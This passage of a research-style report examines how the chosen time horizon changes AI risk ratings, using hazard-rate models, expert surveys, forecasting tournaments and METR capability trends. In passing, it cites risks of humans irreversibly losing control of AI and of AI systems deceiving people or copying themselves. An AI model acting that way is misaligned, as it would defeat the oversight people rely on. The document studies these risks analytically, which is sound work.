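| Rises by 0.1 percentage points a year | 0.15% | 1.7% | 5.8% |
| Doubles every year up to 10% a year, then stays there | 0.14% | 4.4% | 38% |
| Doubles every year up to 2% a year, then stays there | 0.14% | 4.0% | 13% |
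| Doubles every year, but defences halve it every year | 0.10% | 0.5% | 1.0% |

The one-year ratings are nearly the same throughout, but the ten-year ratings range from 1% to near certainty. If the doubling time is longer than about a year and a half, the attack does not overtake the leak within ten years.

A year of experience would hardly help the company choose between the rows, because even a thousand companies that each faced this risk for a year would see only one or two attacks between them under any of the assumptions. *Cautionary tales of survival analysis* (Gregory et al.) describes a similar problem in cancer trials. If statisticians assume that the ratio between two treatments' hazards never changes, a short follow-up of many patients looks as informative about the long term as a long follow-up of a few, but the information about later years comes from the assumption. For AI,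 measured rates of progress can narrow down how fast capabilities grow, but the assessor still has to assume how danger grows with capability.

The result still depends on the assumed doubling times when an assessor averages over them. An assessor who thinks doubling times of one, two and three years are equally likely gets a ten-year probability of 30%, which isn't close to the probability in any of the three cases. About six-sevenths of the 30% comes from the one-year case. The average is a legitimate summary of the assessor's beliefs, but anyone who disputes it should focus on the one-year case.

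*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models human extinction from AI using hazard curves of different shapes. In one version, the hazard is proportional to the logarithm of consumption, so even exponential economic growth raises it by only a fixed amount each year. The expected time to extinction is then inversely proportional to the square root of the growth rate, so doubling the growth rate shortens it by only about 29%. In another version, the hazard rises towards a ceiling. These versions correspond roughly to the rows above in which the hazard rises by a fixed amount or levels off.

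The rating depends as much on how fast defences improve as on how fast the technology grows. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) illustrates this with a technology level that grows as $(1+t)^k$ while independent safety measures divide the danger by $(1+t)^2$. Suppose the hazard rate starts at 1% a year. With $k = 0.5$, the probability of catastrophe is 1.4% over ten years and never exceeds 2%. With $k = 1.5$, it is 4.5% over ten years but keeps rising towards 100%. Even a ten-year horizon therefore gives little hint of how much the two cases differ.

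Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give a reason to expect the hazard rate to fall eventually. As a society gets richer, each extra bit of consumption is worth less to it and its future is worth more, so it should become willing to give up more consumption for safety. Under good policy, the hazard rate first rises and then falls. If that is right, assuming that the hazard rate will keep growing as it does today overstates the risk over a long horizon. The argument depends on governments responding this way, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could overturn it.

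### Danger per month and danger per step

All these examples tie the hazard rate to calendar time. For AI, it may depend more on what the systems can do and how quickly that changes. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of AI regulation, separates two kinds of hazard. State hazard is the danger per month of operating a model at a given capability level. Transition hazard, which Gan calls "step hazard", is the danger per unit of capability gained.

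The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A state risk grows with the time spent in a given state. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives the example of an asteroid of a given size, which is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029 because the planet will have been exposed for longer. A step risk comes from moving to a new state, and it doesn't generally depend on how long the move takes.

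Gan's equations make this precise. Let $F$ be the capability level, $s(F)$ the state hazard and $k(F)$ the transition hazard. Leaving safety research aside for the moment, the hazard rate at any time is

$$s(F) + k(F)\,\frac{dF}{dt}.$$

To find the total for a climb from capability 0 to capability 1, add this up over time and then change the variable from time to capability:

$$\Lambda = \int_0^1 s(F)\,\frac{dt}{dF}\,dF + \int_0^1 k(F)\,dF.$$

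The factor $dt/dF$ is the time spent per unit of capability, so a slower climb makes the state term larger. The transition term does not include time, so a company incurs the same transition hazard whether it makes the climb in one year or five.

A calendar horizon can therefore rank two companies the wrong way round. Suppose both face a state hazard of 0.01 a month and a transition hazard of 0.3 for the whole climb, and the danger ends at the top. The fast company takes 10 months, so its cumulative hazard is 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.40, a 33% chance of catastrophe. The slow company takes 20 months, so its cumulative hazard is 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.50, a 39% chance. But an assessor who rates both over 12 months counts the fast company's whole climb and only three-fifths of the slow company's, so the slow company scores 26% and looks safer.

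In practice, extra time also allows more safety research. In Gan's model, safety knowledge scales down both kinds of hazard, and in the main scenario a month of research at the usual level of effort reduces all later hazard by 8.3%. Slowing down can therefore reduce the total risk, because of what people learn in the extra months. If they learn nothing, giving capability research a lower but constant share of computing power raises the total.

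Gan's scenario, which borrows its main judgments from the AI Futures Project, also shows how unevenly risk can be spread over time. In it, AI goes from automating coding to outperforming top experts in 18 months, with a 75% chance that humans irreversibly lose control. These are illustrative judgments, and Gan notes that others put the risk much lower. Capability grows slowly for a year and then accelerates, so three-quarters of the cumulative hazard falls in the last three months. Under the scenario's formulas, the rating would be about 15% over the first 12 months, about 29% over 15 months, and 75% over the full 18 months.

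A monthly limit has the same weakness. The limit in Gan's scenario, a hazard rate of 0.0492 a month for the whole industry, keeps the risk in any one month below 5%, but it would permit a total risk of 77% over the 30 months that the scenario allows for development. The simulated policies that stay within the limit have a total risk of 2% to 8%, because they are well under it for most of the period. A limit on the cumulative hazard would cap the total risk directly.

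The horizon also changes how much customers appear to lose from a safety policy. In the scenario, the version of one policy with the smallest loss to customers devotes 7.5 months to safety research before development resumes, and customers get no service during that time. They lose 52% of the value of the service over two years but 4.1% over five, because growing computing power and better models make the later years worth much more.

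The transition risk from a given stretch of progress is independent of speed only if the hazard rate is proportional to speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the hazard rate vary with the speed of progress raised to some power. A society that doubles its speed spends half as long on each stretch. With a power of 1, the hazard rate also doubles, so the risk of the stretch stays the same. With a power of 2, the rate quadruples and the risk doubles, which could happen if dangerous new systems interact or overwhelm the people who test them. With a power of one half, doubling the speed reduces the risk by about 29%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner leave open which power is realistic.

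Some writers treat the arrival of superintelligent AI as one large transition. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) describes a spike in risk, after which total risk would probably stop rising, either because the catastrophe had happened or because the system could prevent other catastrophes. A calendar rating of such a spike depends mainly on when the assessor expects it. Suppose the transition carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, and an assessor gives it a 30% chance of coming within five years and an 80% chance of coming within ten. The five-year rating is then 6% and the ten-year rating is 16%. A company deciding how carefully to prepare needs to know the 20% risk of the transition itself, which is the same over both horizons and which the calendar ratings don't show.

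### Harm that is irreversible or already committed

When people can repair a harm, a series of short ratings misses fairly little. An irreversible harm only has to happen once, so the total risk over all the periods matters. If the risk of extinction were a constant 2% a year, it would come to 63% over fifty years and 86% over a century, though every yearly rating would still be 2%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that civilisation can survive indefinitely only if the cumulative hazard over all future time is finite, which roughly means that the world has to keep getting safer.

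Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021) shows how the length of the horizon can change a decision. In its model, humanity faces a constant background risk of extinction of 0.1% a year, which a superintelligent system could remove. Deploying the system is dangerous, but the danger falls by 10% a year as safety improves. The best time to deploy is when the danger has fallen to about 1%. Someone who looked only one year ahead would compare that 1% with the 0.1% risk of waiting another year and would keep waiting, while the background risk added up.

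A short horizon also lowers the severity assigned to a permanent harm. Before any discounting of later harm, a loss that begins at the end of year four and never stops counts for one year under a five-year consequence window and for 46 years under a fifty-year one.

Pupils' dependence on the chatbot adds a further difficulty, because the last chance to prevent serious harm comes well before the harm itself. Suppose schools and the company need three years to stop the yearly inflow of new dependence. To keep the stock below 7 units, they must decide to act within 5.6 years, by which time it has reached 4.9. Nobody has suffered serious harm by then, but a later decision would not prevent it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) quotes a 2002 remark by Bostrom about a much larger version of this problem, the slow erosion of human values. Bostrom's point was that decisions people make soon could make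 such an outcome unavoidable, even if it took a long time to arrive.

A long consequence window doesn't solve this if the exposure window is short. An assessor who counted only the dependence created in the first five years could follow it for a century and never find serious harm, because without new inflow the stock would shrink from 4.4 units. Yet when continued inflow brings the stock to 7 units, more than half of it is left over from those five years.

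Redoing the rating every year helps only if each rating looks far enough ahead. With a five-year horizon, the company would first forecast the serious level at the start of its fifth year. If it acted at once, the inflow would stop three years later, with the stock at 5.9 units. With a one-year horizon, every rating would be zero until the start of the ninth year. The inflow would again stop three years later, but with the stock at 8.5 units. Pupils would live with serious harm for about six years before the stock fell below 7 again, assuming they could still relearn what they had lost.

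## What people answer when asked about different periods: surveys and experiments

There is no record of AI catastrophes to count, so assessors usually ask people how they expect a danger to develop. If respondents answer the same question for several periods, their answers show whether they expect the hazard rate to rise, which had to be assumed in the chatbot examples. But the period stated in a question can by itself change how people judge a risk. Psychologists have tested this by describing the same risk over different periods to different groups.

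### Thirtieth over two years, fifth over ten

For the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026*, respondents rated 33 global risks over the next two years and the next ten. "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" ranked 30th over two years and 5th over ten, the largest rise of any risk on the list.

The World Economic Forum surveyed people from its own network in business, government, universities and civil society in August and September 2025. It reports keeping 1,302 of the 1,564 responses, and 1,105 people rated the severity of at least one risk. They scored each risk's likely impact from 1 (low) to 7 (high) over two years and again over ten, and the Forum ranked the risks by their average scores. AI averaged 3.50 over two years and 5.28 over ten.

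These numbers are ratings, not probabilities. Someone who is sure that AI will do moderate damage and someone who sees a small chance of disaster could both answer 5. Only the two ends of the scale have labels, so nobody can work out how much worse 5.28 is than 3.50. Nearly all the risks scored higher over the longer period, but scores would be likely to rise somewhat even if AI never became more dangerous, because more harm accumulates in ten years than in two.

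Another problem is that a risk's rank depends on the scores of the other 32 risks. Misinformation fell from first to second on the two-year list because geoeconomic confrontation (the use of tariffs, sanctions and similar measures against other countries) climbed eight places to the top. This could have happened even if respondents were no less worried about misinformation. Still, because most scores rise with the horizon, AI's climb up the list at the longer horizon suggests that respondents expect AI risk to worsen more than most other risks.

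It is hard to tell how much worse respondents expect AI risks to get, because the list has separate entries for several harms that AI contributes to. Misinformation ranks second over two years and fourth over ten, and cyber insecurity ranks sixth over two years and eighth over ten. A respondent who fears deepfakes in next year's election may give misinformation a 7 and AI a 2. The World Economic Forum suggests that AI ranks low over two years because respondents may see its risks as distant, or as part of more current risks such as misinformation and armed conflict. If respondents count deepfakes as misinformation in the near future but think of AI more broadly when they imagine 2036, part of AI's rise in the ranking reflects how they classify harms rather than how severe they expect those harms to be.

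The report also includes a one-year ranking, in which AI is 8th. AI therefore ranks 8th, 30th and 5th as the horizon lengthens. The dip comes from differences in the questions, not from an expectation that the danger will fade and then return. For 2026, respondents picked the one risk most likely to cause a global crisis that year, and 4% of them, about 50 people, picked AI. A small group with strong views can put a risk in the top ten this way, but has little effect on the average scores used for the longer horizons.

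In a separate Forum survey covering the same two years, business executives named the five risks most likely to pose the biggest threat to their own country. AI came first in three countries, including Germany, and reached the top five in 20. The executives were judging their own countries rather than the world, so these results don't contradict AI's 30th place, but they do show that the two-year period alone can't explain it.

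Two-year ranks can also change quickly between editions. In the World Economic Forum's *Global risks in 2026 and over the past 5 years* (2026), geoeconomic confrontation ranks ninth on the ten-year list in 2022 and 2023 and first on the two-year list in 2026, but only 19th on the latest ten-year list. Extreme weather was the top two-year risk in 2022 and is now fourth, though it still leads the ten-year list. The two-year list probably follows the news more closely, so it may be a poor guide to measures that take longer than a news cycle to put in place.

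### Five-year probabilities from 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is a better source for actual probabilities. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. It had three rounds between September and November 2025. Of the 272 experts recruited from 37 countries, 214 completed every round.

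Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 to 163 across the 24 risks. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to September 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage on a similar scale to something intangible such as democratic norms.

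The study includes a reason for its horizon, unlike most of the documents that companies and governments use. Saeri and colleagues wanted a period short enough for experts to draw on visible trends, but long enough to include plausible jumps in what AI can do or how people use it. This is a sensible way to include some capability-dependent risks without asking experts for pure speculation. It is less suited to accumulating risks, which may take longer than five years to show.

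The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if companies and governments carried on as they were. With "pragmatic" extra precautions, five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed above 5%. Adding these figures together would be misleading, because the experts weren't asked for the chance of at least one catastrophe, and a world that suffers one is probably more likely to suffer others.

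The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deceiving people, helping to develop weapons or copying themselves. To compare it with a ten-year rating, an assessor might assume a constant hazard rate. The chance of avoiding catastrophe for five years is 78.5%, so the hazard rate is

$$h = -\frac{\ln(0.785)}{5} \approx 0.048,$$

or about 4.8% a year. The chance of avoiding catastrophe for ten years would be $0.785^2$, or about 62%, which gives a ten-year probability of about 38%.

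That 38% is much less certain than it looks. All four rows below agree with the experts' five-year answer.

| How the hazard rate changes | First year | Five years | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves every year | 12% | 21.5% | 22% |
| Stays constant | 4.7% | 21.5% | 38% |
| Doubles every two years | 2.1% | 21.5% | 80% |
| Doubles every year | 0.8% | 21.5% | Over 99.9% |

A constant hazard rate is an odd assumption for this study, because Saeri and colleagues chose five years partly to capture jumps in capability. The experts gave one number for the whole period, so their answers don't show when they expected the danger to be greatest.

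The 21.5% is also an average of answers from people who disagree. If half of them had said 3% and the other half 40%, converting each answer to ten years and then averaging would give 35%, compared with 38% from converting the average. The assumption that nobody takes extra precautions also becomes less believable over longer periods. With pragmatic precautions, the five-year figure for dangerous capabilities was 12%, which is equivalent to about 23% over ten years at a constant hazard rate.

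Losses that build up cause another problem, because experts may differ on whether to add them up over the period. In a pilot, Saeri and colleagues set the threshold for catastrophic financial loss at $10 billion, but they raised it to $100 billion because some of the risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. A steady loss of $15 billion a year comes to $75 billion in five years and $150 billion in ten. An expert who added up the years would call it catastrophic over ten years but not over five, while an expert who had a single disaster in mind would not call it catastrophic over either period.

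Saeri and colleagues warn that the severity scale may suit some risks better than others. Experts may find it easier to picture a security disaster reaching the catastrophic level than a gradual social or economic change doing so. The results for "overreliance and unsafe use", the category closest to pupils' dependence on a chatbot, fit this warning. It ranked 20th by severity, but 8th when all the experts picked the three risks that worried them most. Both questions covered the same five years, so the horizon can't explain the difference. The scale may miss part of what people fear about dependence, or the rankings may differ because only experts who knew the subject rated its severity, while all of them could choose it as a top concern.

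Gradual harms don't always score low, however. Experts gave concentration of power an 18% chance of becoming catastrophic within five years. Their estimate for inequality and unemployment stayed at 11% even with precautions.

The figures are best read as the beliefs of a worried group of specialists. Saeri and colleagues note that people who volunteer for surveys on AI risk may be more concerned than other experts, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with proven track records do.

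### The same forecasters on 2030, 2050 and 2100

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included subject experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about short-term political and economic questions. Participants worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade one another. They gave separate probabilities for 2030, 2050 and 2100, so readers don't have to assume how the hazard changes between those years.

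The table gives the median forecasts that Hadshar reports. A "catastrophe" kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" includes the population falling below 5,000.

| Event and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Nuclear catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.50% | 1.83% | 4% |
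| AI extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Nuclear extinction, superforecasters | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |

The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were ten times as likely as AI to cause extinction by 2030. But they thought AI was three times as likely as nuclear weapons to do so by 2050, and about five times as likely by 2100. For catastrophes short of extinction, they considered nuclear weapons the likelier cause at every horizon, but the ratio fell from fifty to less than two as the horizon lengthened. These forecasts are stronger evidence than the Forum's ranks that the choice of horizon can change priorities, because the forecasters gave probabilities of defined events.

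The forecasts also show that extrapolating from a short-term risk estimate can be misleading. The AI experts' estimate of 0.35% by 2030 covers about eight years. At a constant hazard rate, the risk would reach a little over 3% by 2100, but they forecast 12%. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.01% by 2030 would grow to only about 0.1% by 2100, but they forecast 2.13%.

Neither group's hazard rate keeps rising, though. The experts' medians imply a hazard of roughly 0.04% a year until 2030, 0.24% a year from then until 2050, and 0.15% a year for the rest of the century. The superforecasters' medians follow a similar path at a much lower level. These calculations are rough, because the median forecaster may differ from one date to another. But the pattern looks more like a dangerous transition that most people expect somewhere in the middle of the century than like the chatbot attack whose hazard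 doubled every year.

A follow-up survey asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence arrived by 2070, defined as AI that is cheap and can fully substitute for human labour, or that changes the world just as profoundly. Among the superforecasters who replied, this assumption raised the median chance of human extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the median for 2200 was 3%. The experts' median rose from 2% to 6% by 2100, but was only 7% by 2200. The experts seem to have seen most of the danger in the arrival of such systems or the decades just after it, while the superforecasters gave more weight to the following century.

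The tournament's organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to pay prizes, so for dates after 2030 they rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say. Participants who did this well tended to give lower estimates of risk, but Hadshar points out that nobody knows whether people with this skill also forecast more accurately over such long periods. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the two groups were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions settled by mid-2025, which gives little reason to prefer either group's view of 2100.

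Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that neither side persuaded the other much in four months of discussion, and that the specialists were especially pessimistic about AI in the long run. Yet both groups gave AI the largest share when asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks. They evidently didn't see a low probability for 2030 as a reason to leave the work until later.

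### Separating the date from the pace of progress

A longer horizon allows both more time for something to go wrong and more capable AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) separates these two factors by asking about the same dates in different scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The institute surveyed its panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in May and June 2026, using the tournament's definition of a catastrophe.

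| Median expert's chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute sums this up as a roughly fivefold increase in risk from rapid progress. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but by 2030 the increase is more than twelvefold. The experts gave a 1% chance of catastrophe both for the next four years with rapid progress and for the whole period to 2050 with slow progress. An assessment that states its period but not its assumed pace of progress therefore leaves out something at least as important as the period.

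The pace of AI progress also matters for financial harms. The FBI received reports of nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses in 2025. For 2026, the median expert forecast was $25 billion with slow progress and $31 billion with rapid progress, a 24% difference. By 2031, the forecasts were $46 billion and $70 billion, a 52% difference. A company planning only one year ahead could treat the two scenarios as nearly the same.

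The panel thought a smaller disaster was much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median superforecaster said 70%, and the public said 35%. Both experts and superforecasters thought that such an event, if it happened, had a one-in-four chance of coming by 2031 and an even chance of coming by 2035. Multiplying the experts' medians gives roughly a 16% chance of such an event by 2031 and 31% by 2035, compared with 62% by 2050.

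These figures imply a hazard rate of about 3% to 5% a year throughout, so a constant rate would be a reasonable approximation for this event, though a very poor one for the much larger catastrophes in the tournament. The difference makes sense if today's systems could already cause the smaller event, for example through an error in a power grid, while a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity would need systems that don't exist yet.

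The 16% is also a useful check on the Delphi study. Saeri and colleagues' experts gave a higher figure, 21.5%, to a single category of risk over a similar period, although their threshold for deaths was a million instead of 50. Different definitions explain some of the gap. The Delphi experts could count damage to rights and democracy, and they may have added up harm over several years, while the panel was asked about an event. But the panels also differ. Saeri and colleagues found their results within an order of magnitude of those on forecasting platforms, so one estimate could still be several times another. Changing the group of experts can alter a rating as much as doubling the horizon can.

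Some questions about distant dates are also complicated because someone has to decide whether the event has happened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts of whether most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. Most experts expect this, with a median date of 2050. Such a question measures expectations about the panel's opinion as well as about AI, and the two are easy to confuse. The institute had to revise its report on an earlier round because of an error involving a question of this type, according to a reader's comment on its *Introducing LEAP*.

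### How a thousand-year horizon hides a disagreement

In spring 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people sceptical about AI risk and 11 concerned about it, who spent eight weeks reading and arguing. At the end, the sceptics' median estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.12%. The concerned group's was 20%, more than 160 times as high.

The two groups' forecasts were much closer for the next thousand years, with the sceptics giving a 30% chance of a very bad outcome from AI and the concerned group 40%. This question covered a broader range of outcomes than the one for 2100, including a halving of the population and very low human well-being, so the longer horizon explains only part of the convergence. The concerned group put most of the risk before 2100, while the sceptics spread it more evenly over the thousand years.

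Both groups expected AI to outperform humans in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. They disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Someone who saw only the thousand-year ratings could conclude that the two groups nearly agree, even though the sceptics think there are centuries to prepare.

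### What happens when only the wording changes

In the tournament and the institute's later panel, the same people gave probabilities for several dates, and an event can't be less likely to happen by a later date than by an earlier one. To measure how the stated period alone affects answers, researchers have to ask separate groups of people about different periods.

In 2023, the AI Impacts project surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. Grace and colleagues report the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Different respondents received different versions of a question about the chance of human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

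| Version of the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause it, no period stated | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it, no period stated | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

Adding "within the next 100 years" to the question left the median unchanged and lowered the mean by less than two percentage points. Similarly, extending the period by a century beyond 2100 added little to the AI experts' estimates in the tournament. Naming loss of control of AI as the cause had a larger effect. It raised the estimates, which is illogical because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause such a disaster, so it can't be more likely than all of them together.

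Grey and Segerie quote the 14.4% as the researchers' estimate of "extinction risk", though the question also covered disempowerment. They set it beside well-known personal estimates from scientists and company leaders, such as Geoffrey Hinton's 10–20%, and complain that many of these lack a time frame. The complaint is fair, but the omission probably matters less if the estimates cover either a century or all future time, though it would matter a great deal if some were for 2030.

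AI Impacts also asked about timing in two ways. It asked some researchers for the year by which an event would have a 50% chance of happening, and others for the chance that it would happen within a fixed number of years. The first group tended to expect the event sooner. The EU code of practice asks companies when they will exceed their highest risk tier so far, so it may make the next tier seem closer than it would if it asked for the probability of reaching that tier within two years.

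The description of the event mattered even more. Researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than humans. They gave the same chance that machines could fully automate every occupation by 2116, although the two events sound much the same. An assessor with a 25-year exposure window could include the danger if they used the first date but would leave it out if they used the second.

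### Seat belts, floods and days of the week

Older experiments used risks whose yearly rate the researchers could treat as constant. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage*, started from American accident figures, which put the chance of death on a single car trip at about one in 3.5 million and the chance of a disabling injury at about one in 100,000. Most drivers would ignore both risks, but over a driving life of about 40,000 trips they add up to about a 1% chance of death and a 33% chance of at least one disabling injury. People who considered the lifetime figures became more favourable to seat belts than those who considered a single trip. They gave their opinions on a questionnaire, so the results may not show whether they would wear a seat belt every day for years.

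Keller, Siegrist and Gutscher found much the same for floods in *The Role of the Affect and Availability Heuristics in Risk Communication* (2006). People who read about the risk over a longer period, such as 30 years, thought it more dangerous than people who read about one year. A 1% yearly chance of a flood, for example, comes to a 26% chance of at least one flood over 30 years. Photographs of flooded houses also raised people's sense of danger, and people's own experience of floods affected how they read the figures.

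In both experiments, the longer period raised concern without adding any information, since either figure could be calculated from the other. The forecasters' answers also rose with the period, but by more than a constant yearly risk would produce, because they expected AI to change. A board that receives a two-year probability of an AI disaster may therefore underreact, both because the number looks small and because it excludes the more capable systems that come later.

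A shorter period can make a danger seem worse. In *When a Day Means More than a Year* (2004), Chandran and Menon told people that a health hazard affected a significant number of people either "every day" or "every year". People given the daily version felt the hazard was closer and more concrete, judged their own risk to be higher, and were more inclined to take precautions.

That result doesn't hold for statements that include a count. *How to Make a Risk Seem Riskier* (Bonner and Newell, 2008) compared sentences such as "100 people die from cancer every day" and "36,500 people die from cancer every year". The yearly version generally seemed riskier, presumably because the larger number affected people more than the shorter period did. A company's statement that "some users receive dangerous advice every day" would therefore probably cause more alarm than the same statement with "every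 year", but if the company gave the number of cases, the yearly total might be more alarming.

### Whether distant risks crowd out present ones

People who work on the present harms of AI, such as biased decisions about loans or jobs, sometimes object to long horizons because they fear that talk of human extinction will distract the public from harm that is already happening. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*, using three preregistered online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants. Participants read news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate effects on society, or its benefits, and then said how concerned they were about various harms.

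The catastrophe headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, which worried them much more than catastrophe throughout. This is good evidence about the public's attitudes just after reading a headline, but weaker evidence about a government department or a safety team, where time spent on one risk can't be spent on another.

The ranks in the Forum's survey couldn't have shown this result, because one risk can only move up a list if another moves down. When AI rises from 30th to 5th, it passes 25 other risks, even if respondents are more worried about every one of them.

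## How quickly a rating goes out of date: the record of AI capabilities

Surveys and forecasts record opinions about AI, but testers can partly measure how long a rating of today's models stays true, because they have given successive models the same tasks and can see how fast the scores rise. A better model doesn't immediately make an earlier rating false, but it does mean that the evidence for that rating describes a system people are about to stop using.

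### Ability in hours of human work

METR's task-completion time horizon is the best-known of these measurements. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task in its collection, mostly in software, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success, $p$, to the human time, $t$:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta\log_2 t.$$

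Here $\alpha$ is higher for more capable models, and $\beta$ determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When $p$ is one half, the left side is zero, so the task-completion time horizon is $2^{\alpha/\beta}$. METR also uses the curve to find the time horizon at 80% success, which is always shorter.

METR (2026) reported in January, when it enlarged the collection, that the leading figure had doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Growth has since been faster. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's data file gave a doubling time of about 129 days in October 2026, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158 days. The table shows how much the figure would grow between one assessment and the next.

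| Doubling time | Growth in three months | In six months | In a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven months (2019–2025) | 1.3 times | 1.8 times | 3.3 times |
| 158 days | 1.5 times | 2.2 times | 5 times |
| 129 days | 1.6 times | 2.7 times | 7 times |
| 104 days | 1.8 times | 3.4 times | 11 times |

Extending the trend much further gives strange results. If the doubling time stays at 129 days, there will be about 14 doublings in five years. A model that starts with 12-hour tasks would then be able to do tasks that take a person more than a century of full-time work. Nobody knows what such a task would be or how to test a model on one.

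METR's own collection reached its limit much sooner. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that it couldn't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. Estimates were already imprecise by then. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the current doubling time, going from the lower bound to the upper would take about 15 months.

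### A firmer trend than any point on it

METR's curve assumes that each tenfold increase in human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and estimated the curve's shape from the results of 26 models on 228 tasks. They found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes and stays close to METR's straight line elsewhere. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. Their curves also predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than METR's did, by all twelve of their measures. Most of the improvement came from models with time horizons between 2 and 15 minutes.

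Today's leading models are far past that flat stretch, and Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. Their criticism matters more for future models. The longest tasks in the collection take about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why longer tasks should stay on the straight line. A company that promised to redo its rating whenever the task-completion time horizon doubled might be reacting to almost no change in ability, or to a very large one.

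The human times are also uncertain. Of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and estimated the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. However, a systematic error in the human times could shift the figures for individual models by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, a bias that remains untested.

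At 129 days per doubling, a factor of 2.3 is about five months of progress. The measure is therefore fairly good for estimating how fast a rating goes out of date, but much worse for determining whether a particular model has passed a given threshold.

### Twice the earlier pace

Another measure, Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, merges many benchmarks into one scale. Its points don't translate into hours or anything else familiar, but it can place models that have outgrown any single test. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above the previous record. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, note that this is higher than the earlier trend for reasoning models would have predicted. (Reasoning models work through a problem step by step before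 they answer.)

METR used Anthropic's in-house version of this index to assess the company. From August to October 2026, METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied data on unreleased models. Their finding that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled applies to well-specified tasks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the underlying estimate as a factor of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

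Other analyses of the same benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times. Including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. METR suggested that this drop may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. METR guessed that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also reports this guess. Outsiders can't check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Even for the people who saw it, much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

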